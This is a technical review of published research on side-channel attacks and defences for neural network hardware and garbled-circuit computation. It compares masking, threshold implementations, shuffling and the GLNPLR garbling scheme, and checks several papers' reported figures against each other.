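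ModuloNET has 3.1 times the LUTs and 4.5 times the flip-flops of the unprotected version, with almost no additional latency. On a larger network, the modular arithmetic reduced digit-recognition accuracy by 0.27 percentage points. Dubey and colleagues also proved the main parts secure against an attacker whose probe on one wire reveals every signal that feeds into it since the last flip-flop, so the proof covers glitches, which earlier proofs did not cover.

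The full network takes 1.9 seconds per inference at the test clock of 1.5 MHz, so they recorded two million traces of a version with only 64 neurons per hidden layer. They also recorded ten million traces of a short, randomly chosen part of the inference and found no first-order leakage there.

### How many traces are enough?

Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, argue that withstanding a few million traces is a sensible target. An attacker can also copy a small network from its answers to a few million queries, so making the side channel harder than that would not help the vendor. However, the known query attack covers a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and does not yet extend to more complicated ones. For a larger network, the side channel could remain the easier route even if it required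 several million traces.

The tests also do not cover leakage from the weights themselves. MaskedNet does not split the weights into shares, and its circuit combines a plain weight bit with one share of the data. BoMaNet appears to do the same, because its weight memory did not grow. Correlation power analysis fails here because the attacker cannot predict the masked data, but an attacker with a practice device could try to recognise the weight bits as the chip loads them. As with HWGN2, a test with fixed and random inputs cannot detect this leakage. Dubey and colleagues explicitly exclude such profiled attacks for ModuloNET.

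### The threshold-implementation chip

*Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) describes a manufactured chip that uses a threshold implementation. No part of the circuit handles all the shares of a secret, so even a glitch cannot recombine them. First-order protection of an AND gate takes three shares in this scheme instead of two.

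The chip stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them in a protected circuit. It also masks its random-number generator. An unprotected multiply-and-add operation leaked after about 1,200 traces, while the protected version did not leak within two million traces. Protection raised the energy per operation from 2.1 to 11.5 picojoules, a factor of 5.5. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* reports the same factor and a 64% increase in area.

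| | MaskedNet | BoMaNet | ModuloNET | Threshold chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Kintex-7 FPGA | Spartan-6 FPGA | Spartan-6 FPGA | 28 nm chip |
| Weights | binary | binary | binary | several bits |
| Shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| First-order test passed | 100,000 traces, except sign bit | 2 million, except input layer | 2 million, small network | 2 million, multiply-and-add |
| LUTs | 2.7× | 5.4× | 3.1× | – |
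| Flip-flops | 1.8× | 6.8× | 4.5× | – |
| Total area | not reported | not reported | not reported | 1.64× |
| Time | 2.3× | 1.03× | 1.0× | 1.4× |

*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) lists both BoMaNet's area factor of 5.9 and the threshold chip's 64%. Both figures are correct, but the 64% includes the chip's memory, while the 5.9 covers only LUTs and flip-flops. BoMaNet's memory block count stayed at 163, so including memory would make its overhead look smaller.

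The time figures are also hard to compare. Maji's table gives BoMaNet a latency overhead of 101 times, while the original BoMaNet paper gives 3.5%. Maji's figure is calculated for 50 multiply-and-add operations, presumably one after another, so BoMaNet has no other neurons to process while it waits for its slow adder. The threshold chip's factor of 1.4 is also for 50 operations, so the comparison is consistent, but it is a poor guide to the latency of a complete network.

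BoMaNet also looks about a hundred times worse than MaskedNet when area is multiplied by running time. Dubey and colleagues call this comparison unfair, since the unprotected versions already differ by a factor of 68. MaskedNet adds many values in parallel, while BoMaNet adds them one by one.

### Cheaper defences: shuffling, swapping and skipping

Chips without masked gates need a defence in software. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022) designed masked operations for networks on small embedded devices and reported that these run about two to five times slower. Shuffling adds less to the running time, at most a few per cent with the improved algorithm by Puškáč and colleagues.

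Shuffling can also strengthen a masked chip. In a later version of BoMaNet, Dubey and colleagues start each layer at a random neuron and process the others in their usual order. This takes only 16 more LUTs and 10 more flip-flops. They estimate that a successful attack needs about a million times as many traces, because each layer has about a thousand possible starting points. The estimate assumes that the attacker cannot tell where the layer started, since anyone who could read the starting point from a trace would know the whole order.

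Google's Edge TPU, an off-the-shelf chip for running neural networks, does not let users mask its gates or change the order of its operations. The method in *No TPU Left Behind* changes the training instead. It trains several versions of each layer's weights, increases the differences between them, and ensures that any combination of versions works. For every inference, the device picks one version of each layer at random. The TPU cannot skip operations, so it multiplies the unselected versions by zero.

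This reduces the leakage but doesn't remove it. In a small digit-recognition network with two versions per layer, the highest t-score in the second layer fell from 312 to 101 with 100,000 traces, while the first layer's barely changed, from 155 to 152. According to the paper's analysis, the protection is limited because swapping weights adds variation to the measurements but doesn't change the difference between the averages. Since t-scores grow with the square root of the number of traces, an attacker can make up for the drop from 312 to 101 with about ten times as many traces.

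With eight versions pushed much further apart, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, but its peak stayed slightly above that and the first layer's peak was 42. This test used only 20,000 traces. With 100,000, the scores would be about 2.2 times higher. The defence made inference 2.6 to 5.6 times slower and reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. It may still be worthwhile for a vendor that cannot replace the hardware in devices already in use.

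Other defences rely on approximate computation. Importance-aware pixel pruning, for example, randomly ignores some input pixels and skips the operations on them. An attacker's traces then no longer line up with a fixed set of multiplications, while the network usually still gives the right answer. *Double Strike* attacks such defences, which, unlike masking, leave the values in the remaining operations unprotected.

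### Heat

Masking also assumes that each share leaks independently of the others. On a real chip, neighbouring wires influence each other electrically, so the power drawn by one share can depend on the value of another. Dubey and colleagues cite experiments in which high temperature, voltage or clock frequency made correctly masked FPGA designs leak through this coupling. They did not include such manipulation in their tests.

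In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) extended this research to neural networks and reported that heat caused masked networks to leak through their power consumption. Three of the five researchers also designed HWGN2. An attacker who holds the device can heat it, so passing a leakage test at room temperature does not show that a masked network is safe. Heat cannot cause the same failure in a garbled evaluator, because the chip holds only one of each wire's two labels.

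### Masking and garbling compared

ModuloNET and the binary version of HWGN2 have the same layers, so they can be compared fairly directly. ModuloNET needs 2.9 million clock cycles per inference, which would take 0.15 seconds at HWGN2's clock speed of 20 MHz. HWGN2 reportedly takes 2.31 seconds in its one-instruction mode and receives 9.71 MB from the vendor. ModuloNET uses about three times as many LUTs as HWGN2 in that mode, but works without a connection.

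Masking also needs a lot of fresh randomness. ModuloNET uses 96 random bits per clock cycle, or about 35 MB per inference. The chip can generate these bits itself from a short secret seed, whereas a garbled evaluator has to get its labels and tables from someone who knows the weights. The user's data also stay on the device, so oblivious transfer isn't needed to hide them from a vendor.

In return, the vendor has to leave the weights on hardware the customer holds. Dubey and colleagues assume that BoMaNet's memory is protected, and anyone who gets past that protection obtains the network. If the network were soundly garbled, reading the memory would not be enough to recover it.

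Masking also leaves the network's layout visible. Dubey and colleagues accept this, arguing that someone who knows only the layout still needs training data and computing power to build a copy. A vendor who considers the layout valuable would need private function evaluation, although it is uncertain how well HWGN2 hides the layout in practice.

Hashemi and colleagues object that a masked accelerator needs a new circuit for every network. This is partly true of the FPGA designs. BoMaNet, for instance, runs efficiently only if each hidden layer's size is a multiple of 101. But new weights don't require a new circuit, and Maji's chip can run different fully connected networks and one-dimensional convolutional networks. The limit on masking order is harder to avoid, because protection against second-order attacks requires more shares and more random bits for every AND gate.

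## Recovering the garbler's secret offset from its power use

In a garbled system the weights stay with the garbler, so an attacker who probes the evaluator's chip finds no secret to attack. Levi and Hazay instead consider an attack on the garbler, a small chip whose power use the attacker measures and whose outgoing messages the attacker reads. The attacker does not interfere with the chip and knows the circuit, which is public in ordinary two-party computation. The attacker tries to recover the free-XOR offset Δ, the secret difference between the two labels of every wire.

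An attacker who is also the evaluator can use Δ to find the weights, as with a reused circuit. An eavesdropper can do less with Δ, because the evaluator receives the labels for its own input by oblivious transfer.

### One offset in every gate

The garbler draws a new Δ for each circuit, so an attacker cannot collect thousands of traces of the same secret. But within a single circuit, the garbler uses Δ at every AND gate, each time with different labels, so one trace contains many noisy measurements of Δ.

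The attack uses AND gates that take one of the garbler's own input bits. The garbler sends the label for this bit, A, directly, so an eavesdropper can read it but can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1. When the garbler encrypts the gate's four rows, two of the encryptions use A and two use the wire's other label, A ⊕ Δ. The attacker uses A and a guess for Δ to predict the values the chip handles in the second pair of encryptions.

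Nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ values of Δ, but AES lets the attacker guess one byte at a time. AES first XORs each byte of the key with a byte of the input, then replaces the result with an entry from a fixed table, the S-box. It mixes the bytes with each other only after these two steps, so the attacker tests 256 candidates for each of the 16 bytes, or 4,096 in total.

Suppose a byte of Δ is 00001111 and the attacker compares this value with the wrong guess 00000111. Three gates give these predictions for the number of ones, if the public AES input is zero:

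| Byte of the label sent | After XOR, right guess | After XOR, wrong guess | After S-box, right guess | After S-box, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01011010 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 11110000 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 00001111 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The two sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.98 after the XOR, so a little noise would hide the difference, but only 0.19 after the S-box. Levi and Hazay's attack uses both values.

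The chip also handles each value more than once, for example when it looks up the S-box entry, stores it and reads it again. Levi and Hazay found tens to hundreds of moments in one encryption when the power use depended on the same byte. Their attack combines the measurements from these moments with those from the other gates, which averages out much of the noise.

The attacker does not know which two of the four encryptions use A ⊕ Δ. A random choice is right half the time, so the choices for eight gates are all right once in 256 attempts on average. The attacker can try the combinations and keep the one that fits best. A few wrong choices weaken the attack only slightly. With 16% of the gates wrong, about 4 of the 8 bits in each byte of Δ remained to be guessed; with 32% wrong, about 5 did. Random choices for eight gates include at most two errors about one time in seven.

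### Simulated and measured attacks

In the simulation, Levi and Hazay modelled power use as the number of 1 bits plus random noise. They used eight input gates and repeated each attack 200 times with new labels and a new Δ. With ten samples per encryption, five for each of the two values, the attack always found the right byte. With one sample for each value, about 3 bits per byte remained unknown.

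The simulation favours the attacker because each additional sample has independent noise. On a real chip, neighbouring samples share some of their noise, so adding samples helps the attacker less.

Levi and Hazay used measurements from an STM32F415, a 32-bit microcontroller, running AES in software. They write that the chip was garbling a circuit, but they also appear to credit the traces used in the attack to SCAAML, an earlier project on attacking AES. The traces may therefore come from ordinary AES runs to which the researchers assigned labels and offsets afterwards.

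On these traces, the simple correlation attack narrowed Δ down substantially only with the maximum number of samples, or when guessing 16 bits at a time, which let it use ten intermediate values. A profiled attack, which needs practice traces from a similar device, did much better, with high success rates at four to six samples per value.

The abstract reports "fifth/first-order attack Success-Rates of 0.65/0.7" for eight gates. A first-order success means the right value is the attacker's best guess, and a fifth-order success means it is among the best five. The fifth-order rate cannot be lower than the first-order rate in the same experiment, so the two figures probably come from different attacks, 0.65 from the simple one and 0.7 from the profiled one. They are also more likely to come from the measured traces than from the simulation, where the attack reached a success rate of 1.

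In the detailed results, these rates are for a single byte. If the attacker finds each byte with probability 0.7 and the bytes are independent, all 16 best guesses are right only 0.3% of the time. The attacker would usually also have to try the next-best guesses. An attacker who is the evaluator can check a candidate for Δ at any AND gate, because with the right Δ three of the four combinations of input labels give the same output label.

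How long this search takes depends on the guessing entropy, the number of bits left to guess. According to the abstract, three gates reduce it from 128 bits to about 48. But the detailed results for three gates give 4 bits per byte, or 64 bits over 16 bytes. The figure of 48 matches the 3 bits per byte from the simulation with eight gates. A well-equipped attacker could feasibly search 2⁴⁸ candidates, but 2⁶⁴ is about 65,000 times as many.

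The measured attack also relies on assumptions that favour the attacker. Levi and Hazay assume that the attacker has the garbler's labels and can cut the long trace into perfectly aligned pieces, one for each encryption. Except in the test with wrong gates, they also assume that the attacker picks the right encryptions. They expect a garbler built in hardware to give a weaker signal than one in software, so an attack on it would need more gates.

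A neural network has plenty of gates for the attack, since even one 8-bit multiplication has eight times as many AND gates at its input as the tests used. If the vendor uses the more efficient half-gate for weight bits it knows, the garbler hashes only the labels of the user's wires. An eavesdropper does not see these labels, but the user has one label from each pair and could still attempt the attack.

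### What the evaluator can leak

Levi and Hazay give two reasons why the same attack cannot work on the evaluator. The evaluator decrypts only one row per gate, so there is less to measure. More importantly, it computes only with the labels it holds and never handles any of them XORed with Δ, so no power measurement can confirm a guess about Δ.

This protects the garbler's secrets but does not hide the evaluator's input from the garbler. The garbler knows both labels of every wire and only needs to learn which one the evaluator is using. Li, Sun and colleagues, in *Leakage-Resilience of Circuit Garbling*, point out that a single leaked bit of the label can be enough. They consider this leakage hard to prevent even with masking, because the evaluator uses each label in several operations, each of which can leak.

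Berti and Levi (2025), in *Leakage-Resilient Multi-Party Computation*, propose a defence based on ElGamal, a public-key encryption method that allows some computation on encrypted values. They say that no concrete solution to the threat existed. In a garbled neural network, a vendor with access to measurements from the customer's chip could read the customer's data. The weights are not at risk, since they belong to the vendor.

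### Why HWGN2 escapes the attack

Levi and Hazay published their preprint in July 2022, a month before the HWGN2 preprint, in which Hashemi and colleagues attribute HWGN2's immunity to its hidden function.

This argument has some merit, because Levi and Hazay's attacker uses the circuit's layout to divide the trace into gates and to find the AND gates at the input. An attacker who does not know the layout would find this step harder.

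But hiding the function would probably not stop the attack. A universal circuit is public, and the garbler supplies the secret description of the network as additional input, which gives the attacker more labels. Even with a hidden circuit, AND gates could stand out in the trace, because the garbler encrypts rows for them and not for XOR gates.

Δ is protected because the garbling happens on the vendor's computer, which the attacker cannot reach. Garbling in advance would not be enough, because an attacker who recorded the computer's power use during garbling could keep the trace and analyse it once the labels reached the customer's device. A garbler inside the device, such as the smartcard that Järvinen and colleagues suggested, would lack this protection.

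### Repairs that keep free-XOR

Levi and Hazay suggest several countermeasures for further research. One is to use a method by Bellare and colleagues to combine both input labels, A and B, before encrypting. The garbler computes 2A ⊕ 4B ⊕ g, where g is the gate's number and the multiplications are in a finite field. An eavesdropper knows A but not B, so they cannot predict the result.

Another countermeasure is to place an XOR gate in front of each AND gate at the input. Its second input is a constant 0 whose label the eavesdropper does not have. The XOR gate leaves the bit unchanged but gives it a new label that the eavesdropper cannot predict. With free-XOR, the additional gate requires no communication.

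Neither change should stop an attacker who is also the evaluator, since the evaluator holds a label for each input of every gate. In the first method, the evaluator knows K = 2A ⊕ 4B ⊕ g, and the garbler also processes K ⊕ 2Δ. The attacker can guess 2Δ byte by byte and calculate Δ from it. This attacker could also use AND gates deep inside the network, where an eavesdropper knows no labels.

Masking the garbler's AES protects against both kinds of attacker. Levi and Hazay estimate the overhead of masking at a factor of 2 to 10, depending on the required security. They expect low-order masking to be enough, because the attacker gets few measurements from each circuit. The garbler could also process the gates in a secret random order, so the attacker cannot match pieces of the trace to labels.

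### GLNPLR: replacing the labels at every gate

Li and colleagues take a different approach with GLNPLR, a garbling scheme from 2024. Every encryption still leaks a little about its key, but the garbler uses each key only once or twice, so an attacker never has enough measurements of one secret to average out the noise.

This rules out a shared offset. Li and colleagues could not find a way to keep free-XOR, so they started from an older scheme by Gueron and colleagues in which each wire has two independent labels. Independent labels alone are not enough, because a wire can feed many gates, and the garbler uses the wire's labels as keys at each gate. In a circuit that multiplies two 8 × 8 matrices of 128-bit numbers, Li and colleagues counted 13,185 wires that feed at least 200 gates each. Neural networks have the same problem. In HWGN2's largest test network, each pixel goes to 1,024 neurons,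 so with 8-bit weights and a separate multiplier for each weight, a single pixel bit would feed 8,192 AND gates.

GLNPLR therefore gives a wire a separate pair of labels for each gate it feeds. The garbler uses the original label as a key to encrypt two public constants. One result becomes the label for the first gate, and the other becomes the key for the next step. The evaluator can compute the same chain from the one label it holds.

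XOR gates are no longer free, because each wire now has its own difference between labels. For an XOR gate with inputs a and b, the garbler sends one row:

T = Δₐ ⊕ Δ_b

Here Δₐ and Δ_b are the differences for the two wires. The evaluator XORs its two labels, and also XORs in T if its label for b has select bit 1. This replaces Δ_b with Δₐ, so the result is one of two strings, depending on the output bit. The evaluator uses this string as an encryption key to compute the new output label.

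In GLNPLR, an XOR gate takes one row of 16 bytes and an AND gate takes three, or about 48 bytes. With half-gates, an XOR gate takes no bytes and an AND gate takes 32. The AES circuit that Li and colleagues use as an example has about 6,800 AND gates and 25,100 XOR gates, so its size rises from 218 kilobytes with half-gates to 728 kilobytes with GLNPLR.

### What the proof assumes

Li and colleagues prove that a curious evaluator who also measures the garbler's leakage learns nothing about the garbler's input beyond what the output reveals. In their proof, the simulator from the ordinary proof must also fake this leakage.

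The proof treats AES as an ideal cipher, which behaves like a random permutation for each key. It also assumes that an attacker cannot work out a key from the leakage of the few encryptions that produce or use it. This assumption is fairly modest because it allows part of the key to leak each time.

The assumptions about XOR operations are much stricter. When the garbler encrypts the rows of an AND gate, it XORs the output labels with other secret values, and this must not reveal even one bit of them. The output label for 0 belongs in three of the four rows, so for random input bits, the evaluator would be right 75% of the time by always guessing that its label stands for 0. Li and colleagues show that if the garbler leaks one bit of the first row's output label, the evaluator can compare it with the label it holds. They calculate that when the leaked bit matches, the chance that the evaluator's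 label stands for 0 rises to 90%. But their calculation leaves out matches that happen by chance, and including them gives about 81%.

Li and colleagues note that careless implementations often leak the number of ones in an XOR result, which is enough to violate the assumption. The garbler's XOR operations therefore still need protection, such as masking. The proof also requires that operations on select bits leak nothing, and it does not cover the evaluator's leakage or the oblivious transfer.

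The proof's guarantee weakens as the number of AND gates grows, because its upper limit on the attacker's advantage includes four terms for XOR leakage for each AND gate. If each term is one in a billion, they add up to about 0.003% for the AES circuit. A network with 2.9 million weights and 60 AND gates per multiplication has about 174 million AND gates, which brings the total to about 70%. The proof would therefore guarantee very little for a network of that size, though this does not mean that an attack exists.

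### Speed compared with masked half-gates

Li and colleagues compared GLNPLR with half-gates that use AES with second-order masking, running both on a two-core virtual machine on an Apple M1. They report that GLNPLR garbles the AES circuit 60 times faster over a 2 Gbit/s connection if it can use the processor's AES instructions, and five times faster if it cannot.

They also report how many gates per second each version handles. The times for one AES circuit follow from these rates:

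| | 2 gigabits per second | 300 megabits per second | 50 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gates, unprotected, with AES instructions | 0.9 ms | 5.8 ms | 36 ms |
| Half-gates, second-order masking | 189 ms | 189 ms | 189 ms |
| GLNPLR with AES instructions | 4.0 ms | 19 ms | 117 ms |
| GLNPLR without AES instructions | 37 ms | 36 ms | 117 ms |

By these figures, GLNPLR with AES instructions is 47 times faster than masked half-gates at 2 gigabits per second, not 60 times. The factor of five for the version without AES instructions is consistent with the figures.

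Much of the larger factor comes from the AES instructions, which the masked version does not use. The factor of five is a better measure of the scheme itself, and the right one for a chip without those instructions. The GLNPLR figures do not include protection for the XOR operations. If first-order masking is enough against an attack with so few measurements, as Levi and Hazay's suggestion implies, a fair comparison would also use a faster version of half-gates.

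GLNPLR's speed advantage shrinks on slower connections because it sends more data. At 50 megabits per second, it is only 1.6 times faster than masked half-gates, with or without AES instructions.

Giving up free-XOR increases the size of a garbled circuit, especially for neural networks with binary weights. Each weight needs one XNOR gate and roughly one adder, which consists of one AND gate and four XOR gates. These gates take 32 bytes per weight with half-gates and about 128 with GLNPLR. A binary version of HWGN2's largest network would therefore need about 370 MB per inference instead of 93 MB. Li and colleagues leave restoring free-XOR in a leakage-resilient scheme to future research.

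## Reading private inputs from timing and from the order of encryption

An attacker who recovers Δ still has to work out the secret bits from it. Two other attacks on garbling software recover the bits directly, one from the time the garbler takes and the other from the order in which it encrypts a gate's rows. Both exploit code that handles a 0 differently from a 1, even though the cryptography is sound. When a vendor garbles a neural network, the secret bits include the weights.

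### How an input bit changes the running time

*Time Is Money, Friend!* by Hashemi, Forte and Ganji presents Goblin, a timing attack on garbling frameworks, the software libraries that most projects use to garble circuits. The attacker runs a program on the same processor as the garbler, for instance as another customer of the same cloud service. The attacker needs no special privileges, sees none of the messages and does not know the circuit.

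With free-XOR, the garbler sends the label A₀ if its input bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it fetches Δ from memory and computes A₀ ⊕ Δ, which takes slightly longer. The function that garbles the gate contains a similar branch. Hashemi and colleagues write that a 1 also causes an extra encryption, but the simplified code in their paper shows only extra XOR operations and memory access.

The difference is tiny while Δ is in the cache, where the processor can read it in a few clock cycles. Reading it from main memory takes hundreds of cycles. The attacker's program therefore keeps filling the cache with random numbers, which pushes Δ out and makes every 1 take longer to process.

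The attacker then groups the gates by time. If four AND gates take 900, 1,210, 1,190 and 910 cycles, the slower two correspond to 1s, so the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0. Goblin does this with k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar measurements, so the attacker doesn't need a practice device.

XOR gates complicate the sorting because they require no encryption and are much faster than AND gates, whatever the bit. Goblin therefore splits the measurements at the median, treats the slower half as AND gates and the faster half as XOR gates, and rescales each half before clustering. This suits the 256-bit multiplier in the tests, which has 256 gates of each type at its input. The AES circuit has 96 AND gates and 32 XOR gates at its input, so a median split puts a third of the AND gates in the half treated as XOR gates. Goblin still did better on AES than on the multiplier, and Hashemi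 and colleagues do not discuss why the misplaced gates did no harm.

### How well the timing attack works

Hashemi and colleagues first searched five frameworks with a program that finds branches whose running time depends on secret data. It found such branches in JustGarble, TinyGarble and Obliv-C, but none in EMP-toolkit or ABY. The team then attacked the first three on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-7700 processor. The test circuits were AES, the hash function SHA-3, multiplication, addition and Hamming distance. None was a neural network, although multiplication and addition make up most of a neural network's computation.

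Each attack used a single run. Hashemi and colleagues repeated it for 1,000 random inputs per circuit and measured the share of input bits they recovered. For AES, they recovered more than 90% on average, even with half-gates, which make the attack harder because they add a third group of gates with its own typical running time. In a longer series with up to 100,000 inputs, the average settled at around 97% for 128-bit addition and Hamming distance, while multiplication remained harder to attack. In 11 of 1,000 runs, the random numbers had not fully displaced Δ from the cache, and the success rate ranged from 60% to 100%.

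The average was close to 100% for inputs to AND gates, but ranged from 65% to 100% across circuits for inputs to XOR gates. In a garbled network with 8-bit weights, the weight bits go into AND gates, where the attack is strongest. Binary weights go into XNOR gates, which the frameworks treat like XOR, so they should be harder to read.

If the attacker gets 97% of the bits right, they recover an 8-bit weight in full 78% of the time. But the vendor garbles the same weights again for every inference, so the attacker can measure the same bits repeatedly. Fresh labels don't prevent this because the delay depends on the bit, not the label. If errors are independent between runs, the attacker would get 99.7% of the bits and 98% of the weights right by taking the majority result of three runs. Errors caused by the gate type would recur in every run, so this wouldn't correct them.

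These success rates assume that the attacker can time each gate very accurately. Hashemi and colleagues inserted the time measurements into the frameworks' source code, immediately before and after the function that garbles a gate. A real attacker cannot do that and would have to work out from outside the program when each gate starts. The researchers suggest that cache activity could show when garbling begins, but did not test such an attack.

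Hashemi and colleagues also tested the attack without filling the cache. The success rate could then fall to almost 50% for JustGarble and Obliv-C, which is no better than guessing, but it still averaged at least 95% for TinyGarble. They explain that the other frameworks keep Δ at a fixed memory address, while TinyGarble holds it in processor registers that other data can overwrite.

The garbler can prevent this leak by doing the same work for both values. It computes both labels every time and then selects one without a branch, which takes slightly more computation. Hashemi and colleagues list EMP-toolkit, ABY and Obliv-C as frameworks that already work this way, but they found four leaky branches in Obliv-C and attacked it successfully, so it should not be on the list. They also considered restricting access to precise timers, but some ordinary programs need these, and an attacker can replace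 the timer with a program that counts.

### One encryption that both parties perform

The second attack, by Shen and Jin, also works on frameworks without leaky branches. It relies on the evaluator repeating part of the garbler's work.

In the frameworks, the garbler encrypts the four rows of the AND gate from the first section in truth-table order: A₀ with B₀, A₀ with B₁, A₁ with B₀, and A₁ with B₁. It then sorts the rows by select bits before sending them. The evaluator holds A₁ and B₁. To open its row, it runs AES with the same key and data that the garbler used for the fourth encryption, so the two power traces resemble each other.

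Suppose the attacker measures the power at four moments of each encryption and subtracts the average for that moment. With invented numbers, the comparison could look like this:

| Encryption | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Correlation with evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbler's first (0, 0) | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Garbler's second (0, 1) | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Garbler's third (1, 0) | 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 | −0.49 |
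| Garbler's fourth (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −4 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Evaluator's only one | 2 | 3 | −6 | 1 | – |

The fourth encryption matches, so a and b are both 1. The attacker learns this without seeing any label or encrypted row, and without needing to know Δ.

With half-gates, the garbler encrypts the two labels of each input wire separately, first the one for 0 and then the one for 1. The evaluator repeats one encryption from each pair, and matching it to the garbler's encryption reveals one bit.

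The attack works on every AND gate in the circuit, including those deep inside the network, so it exposes the weights, the user's data and the intermediate results. XOR gates involve no encryption, but the attacker can work out their outputs from bits read elsewhere.

The half-gate for weight bits that the vendor knows takes less computation but gives only slight protection. The garbler encrypts only the labels of the user's wire, so the match reveals only the user's bit. But the product of the two bits then goes to the adders, which have their own AND gates. If the user's bit is 1, the product equals the weight bit, and the attacker can read it at those gates.

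### Results on three pairs of devices

Shen and Jin tested whether they could find the matching encryption on small processors and FPGAs:

| | One ARM board | Two FPGA boards | Two different ARM boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbler | Cortex-M4 | Artix-7 | Cortex-M4 |
| Evaluator | the same board | Artix-7 | Cortex-M0 |
| Gates tested | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct match among four rows | 100% | 79.58% | 100% |

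Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The two scores of 100% depend on choosing the right moments in the traces. On the single ARM board, the score was 89.9% with seven moments, 100% with 140, and 92.35% with all 7,000. Using all of them lowered the score because most moments do not depend on the data and only add noise.

The two ARM processors take different numbers of clock cycles for one encryption, so the attacker cannot compare their traces point by point. Shen and Jin recorded 1,000 practice traces on each board with the same data. For each informative moment in the evaluator's trace, they chose the moment in the garbler's trace that varied most closely with it, and used these pairs in the attack. Choosing the pairs took under four minutes, and reading a gate took 0.032 seconds. At that speed, reading one gate for each weight bit of HWGN2's largest test network would take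 about nine days on one computer.

The FPGA experiment imitates a cloud service in which several customers share a chip. Shen and Jin built a voltage sensor from the FPGA's own logic, as a malicious customer could, instead of using a probe. They report that the AES circuit ran at 50 MHz and finished in ten cycles, and that the sensor ran at 25 MHz and captured 20 samples per encryption. Those frequencies would give only five samples. Twenty would fit a sensor running at twice the AES circuit's frequency, not half.

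On the FPGAs, the right row was among the two best guesses 94.49% of the time. With half-gates, each match was right 90.83% of the time, so both bits of an AND gate would be right about 82% of the time.

An accuracy of 90.83% per reading may be enough to recover a neural network's weights. An 8-bit multiplication uses each weight bit in eight AND gates, so if the circuit treats the weights as ordinary inputs, the attacker reads each bit eight times. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over the eight readings is right 99.8% of the time. Shen and Jin suggest a more general way to correct errors, in which the attacker starts with the clearest matches and uses the known circuit to check the doubtful ones. Their data show that clear matches are more often right, but they did not carry out the correction.

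None of these tests ran a garbling framework. The boards encrypted random strings in place of wire labels, and Shen and Jin assumed that the attacker can cut the long trace into aligned pieces, one for each encryption. Some frameworks interleave their encryptions, computing each round of AES for all rows before starting the next round. Shen and Jin imitated this on the ARM board and again reached 100%, this time with 87 moments. They did not attack a desktop or server processor, which a vendor would probably use for garbling. They expect that a modern processor may require additional techniques, such as interrupting the program after every instruction.

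### An attacker who measures both parties

Goblin requires access only to the garbler's processor and reveals only the garbler's input. Shen and Jin's attack requires power traces from both the garbler and the evaluator for the same garbled circuit. The attacker also has to know the circuit to divide the traces into gates, and needs practice devices of the same types.

A cloud provider that hosts both parties has this kind of access, as does the owner of a machine that runs both. Putting the garbler and evaluator in one chip package would let a single probe reach both. Shen and Jin also point out that an attacker who has broken into both servers could use remote attacks that read a processor's power use through software.

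A customer who holds the evaluator has an advantage over an outsider, because they know the labels on their own device and can average out noise by repeating an encryption as often as they like. They would still need a trace recorded while the garbler runs.

Many secure computation protocols assume that certain parties do not collude. Shen and Jin describe a system in which several sensors supply private data, one party garbles the circuit and another evaluates it. The garbler knows what each label stands for and the evaluator knows which labels are in use, so the two could recover the sensors' data by pooling what they know.

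An attacker who measures both parties' devices can combine the same two pieces of knowledge even if both parties are honest. Shen and Jin therefore argue that the assumption must also cover the physical devices. Giving the two roles to companies that distrust each other isn't enough if both rent servers from the same provider.

### Repairing the frameworks

Shen and Jin reviewed seven open-source frameworks and found the revealing order in all of them. Hashemi and colleagues had examined five of the seven for leaky branches:

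| Framework | Leaky branches | Order of encryption reveals bits |
|---|---|---|
| JustGarble | 11 | yes |
| TinyGarble | 7 with free-XOR, 4 with half-gates | yes |
| Obliv-C | 4 | yes, except in one function |
| EMP-toolkit | 0 | yes |
| ABY | 0 | yes |
| ABY3 | not examined | yes |
| MOTION | not examined | yes |

Removing the branches does not solve the second problem, as EMP-toolkit and ABY show. According to Shen and Jin, all seven frameworks also combine the labels using Bellare and colleagues' method, which resists Levi and Hazay's attack. That method does not help here, since both parties still encrypt the same value.

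The second repair adds almost no computation. The garbler must encrypt the rows in a random order, and the select bits it already has can provide the randomness. If it encrypts the rows in the order it will send them, a match reveals only the select bits of the labels that the evaluator holds, which are independent of the real bits. One function in Obliv-C already works this way, but the function for half-gates, which programs use more often, does not.

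Masking AES could also make the two traces harder to match, but it would take more hardware or time. A random order alone would not stop Goblin, because the garbler would still take longer to prepare a 1 than a 0, so a framework needs both a random order and a fix for the timing difference.

Hashemi and colleagues notified the owners of the three frameworks they attacked, but neither they nor Shen and Jin report a fix for any of them. Shen and Jin reviewed the versions available on 28 May 2024, so their review does not show whether later versions are safe. A vendor can check the order of encryption before using a framework by reading a few lines of its garbling function.

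### What remains exposed in HWGN2

Hashemi and colleagues used JustGarble for HWGN2, the framework in which the later analysis found the most leaky branches. Their garbling computer had an i7-7700, the same processor model as in the Goblin tests. A customer who measures only the evaluator cannot carry out either attack, but HWGN2's leakage tests did not cover the garbling computer.

The weights remain exposed on that computer. If the vendor garbles on a rented server, another customer of the same cloud service could try Goblin. Hiding the network's layout would not prevent this, because Goblin works without knowledge of the circuit. With a universal circuit, the timing could reveal the layout as well as the weights, since both are part of the garbler's input.

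Garbling in advance does not help either. If a vendor prepares 10,000 garbled circuits, an attacker on the server could record all 10,000 runs before the vendor delivers the first device.

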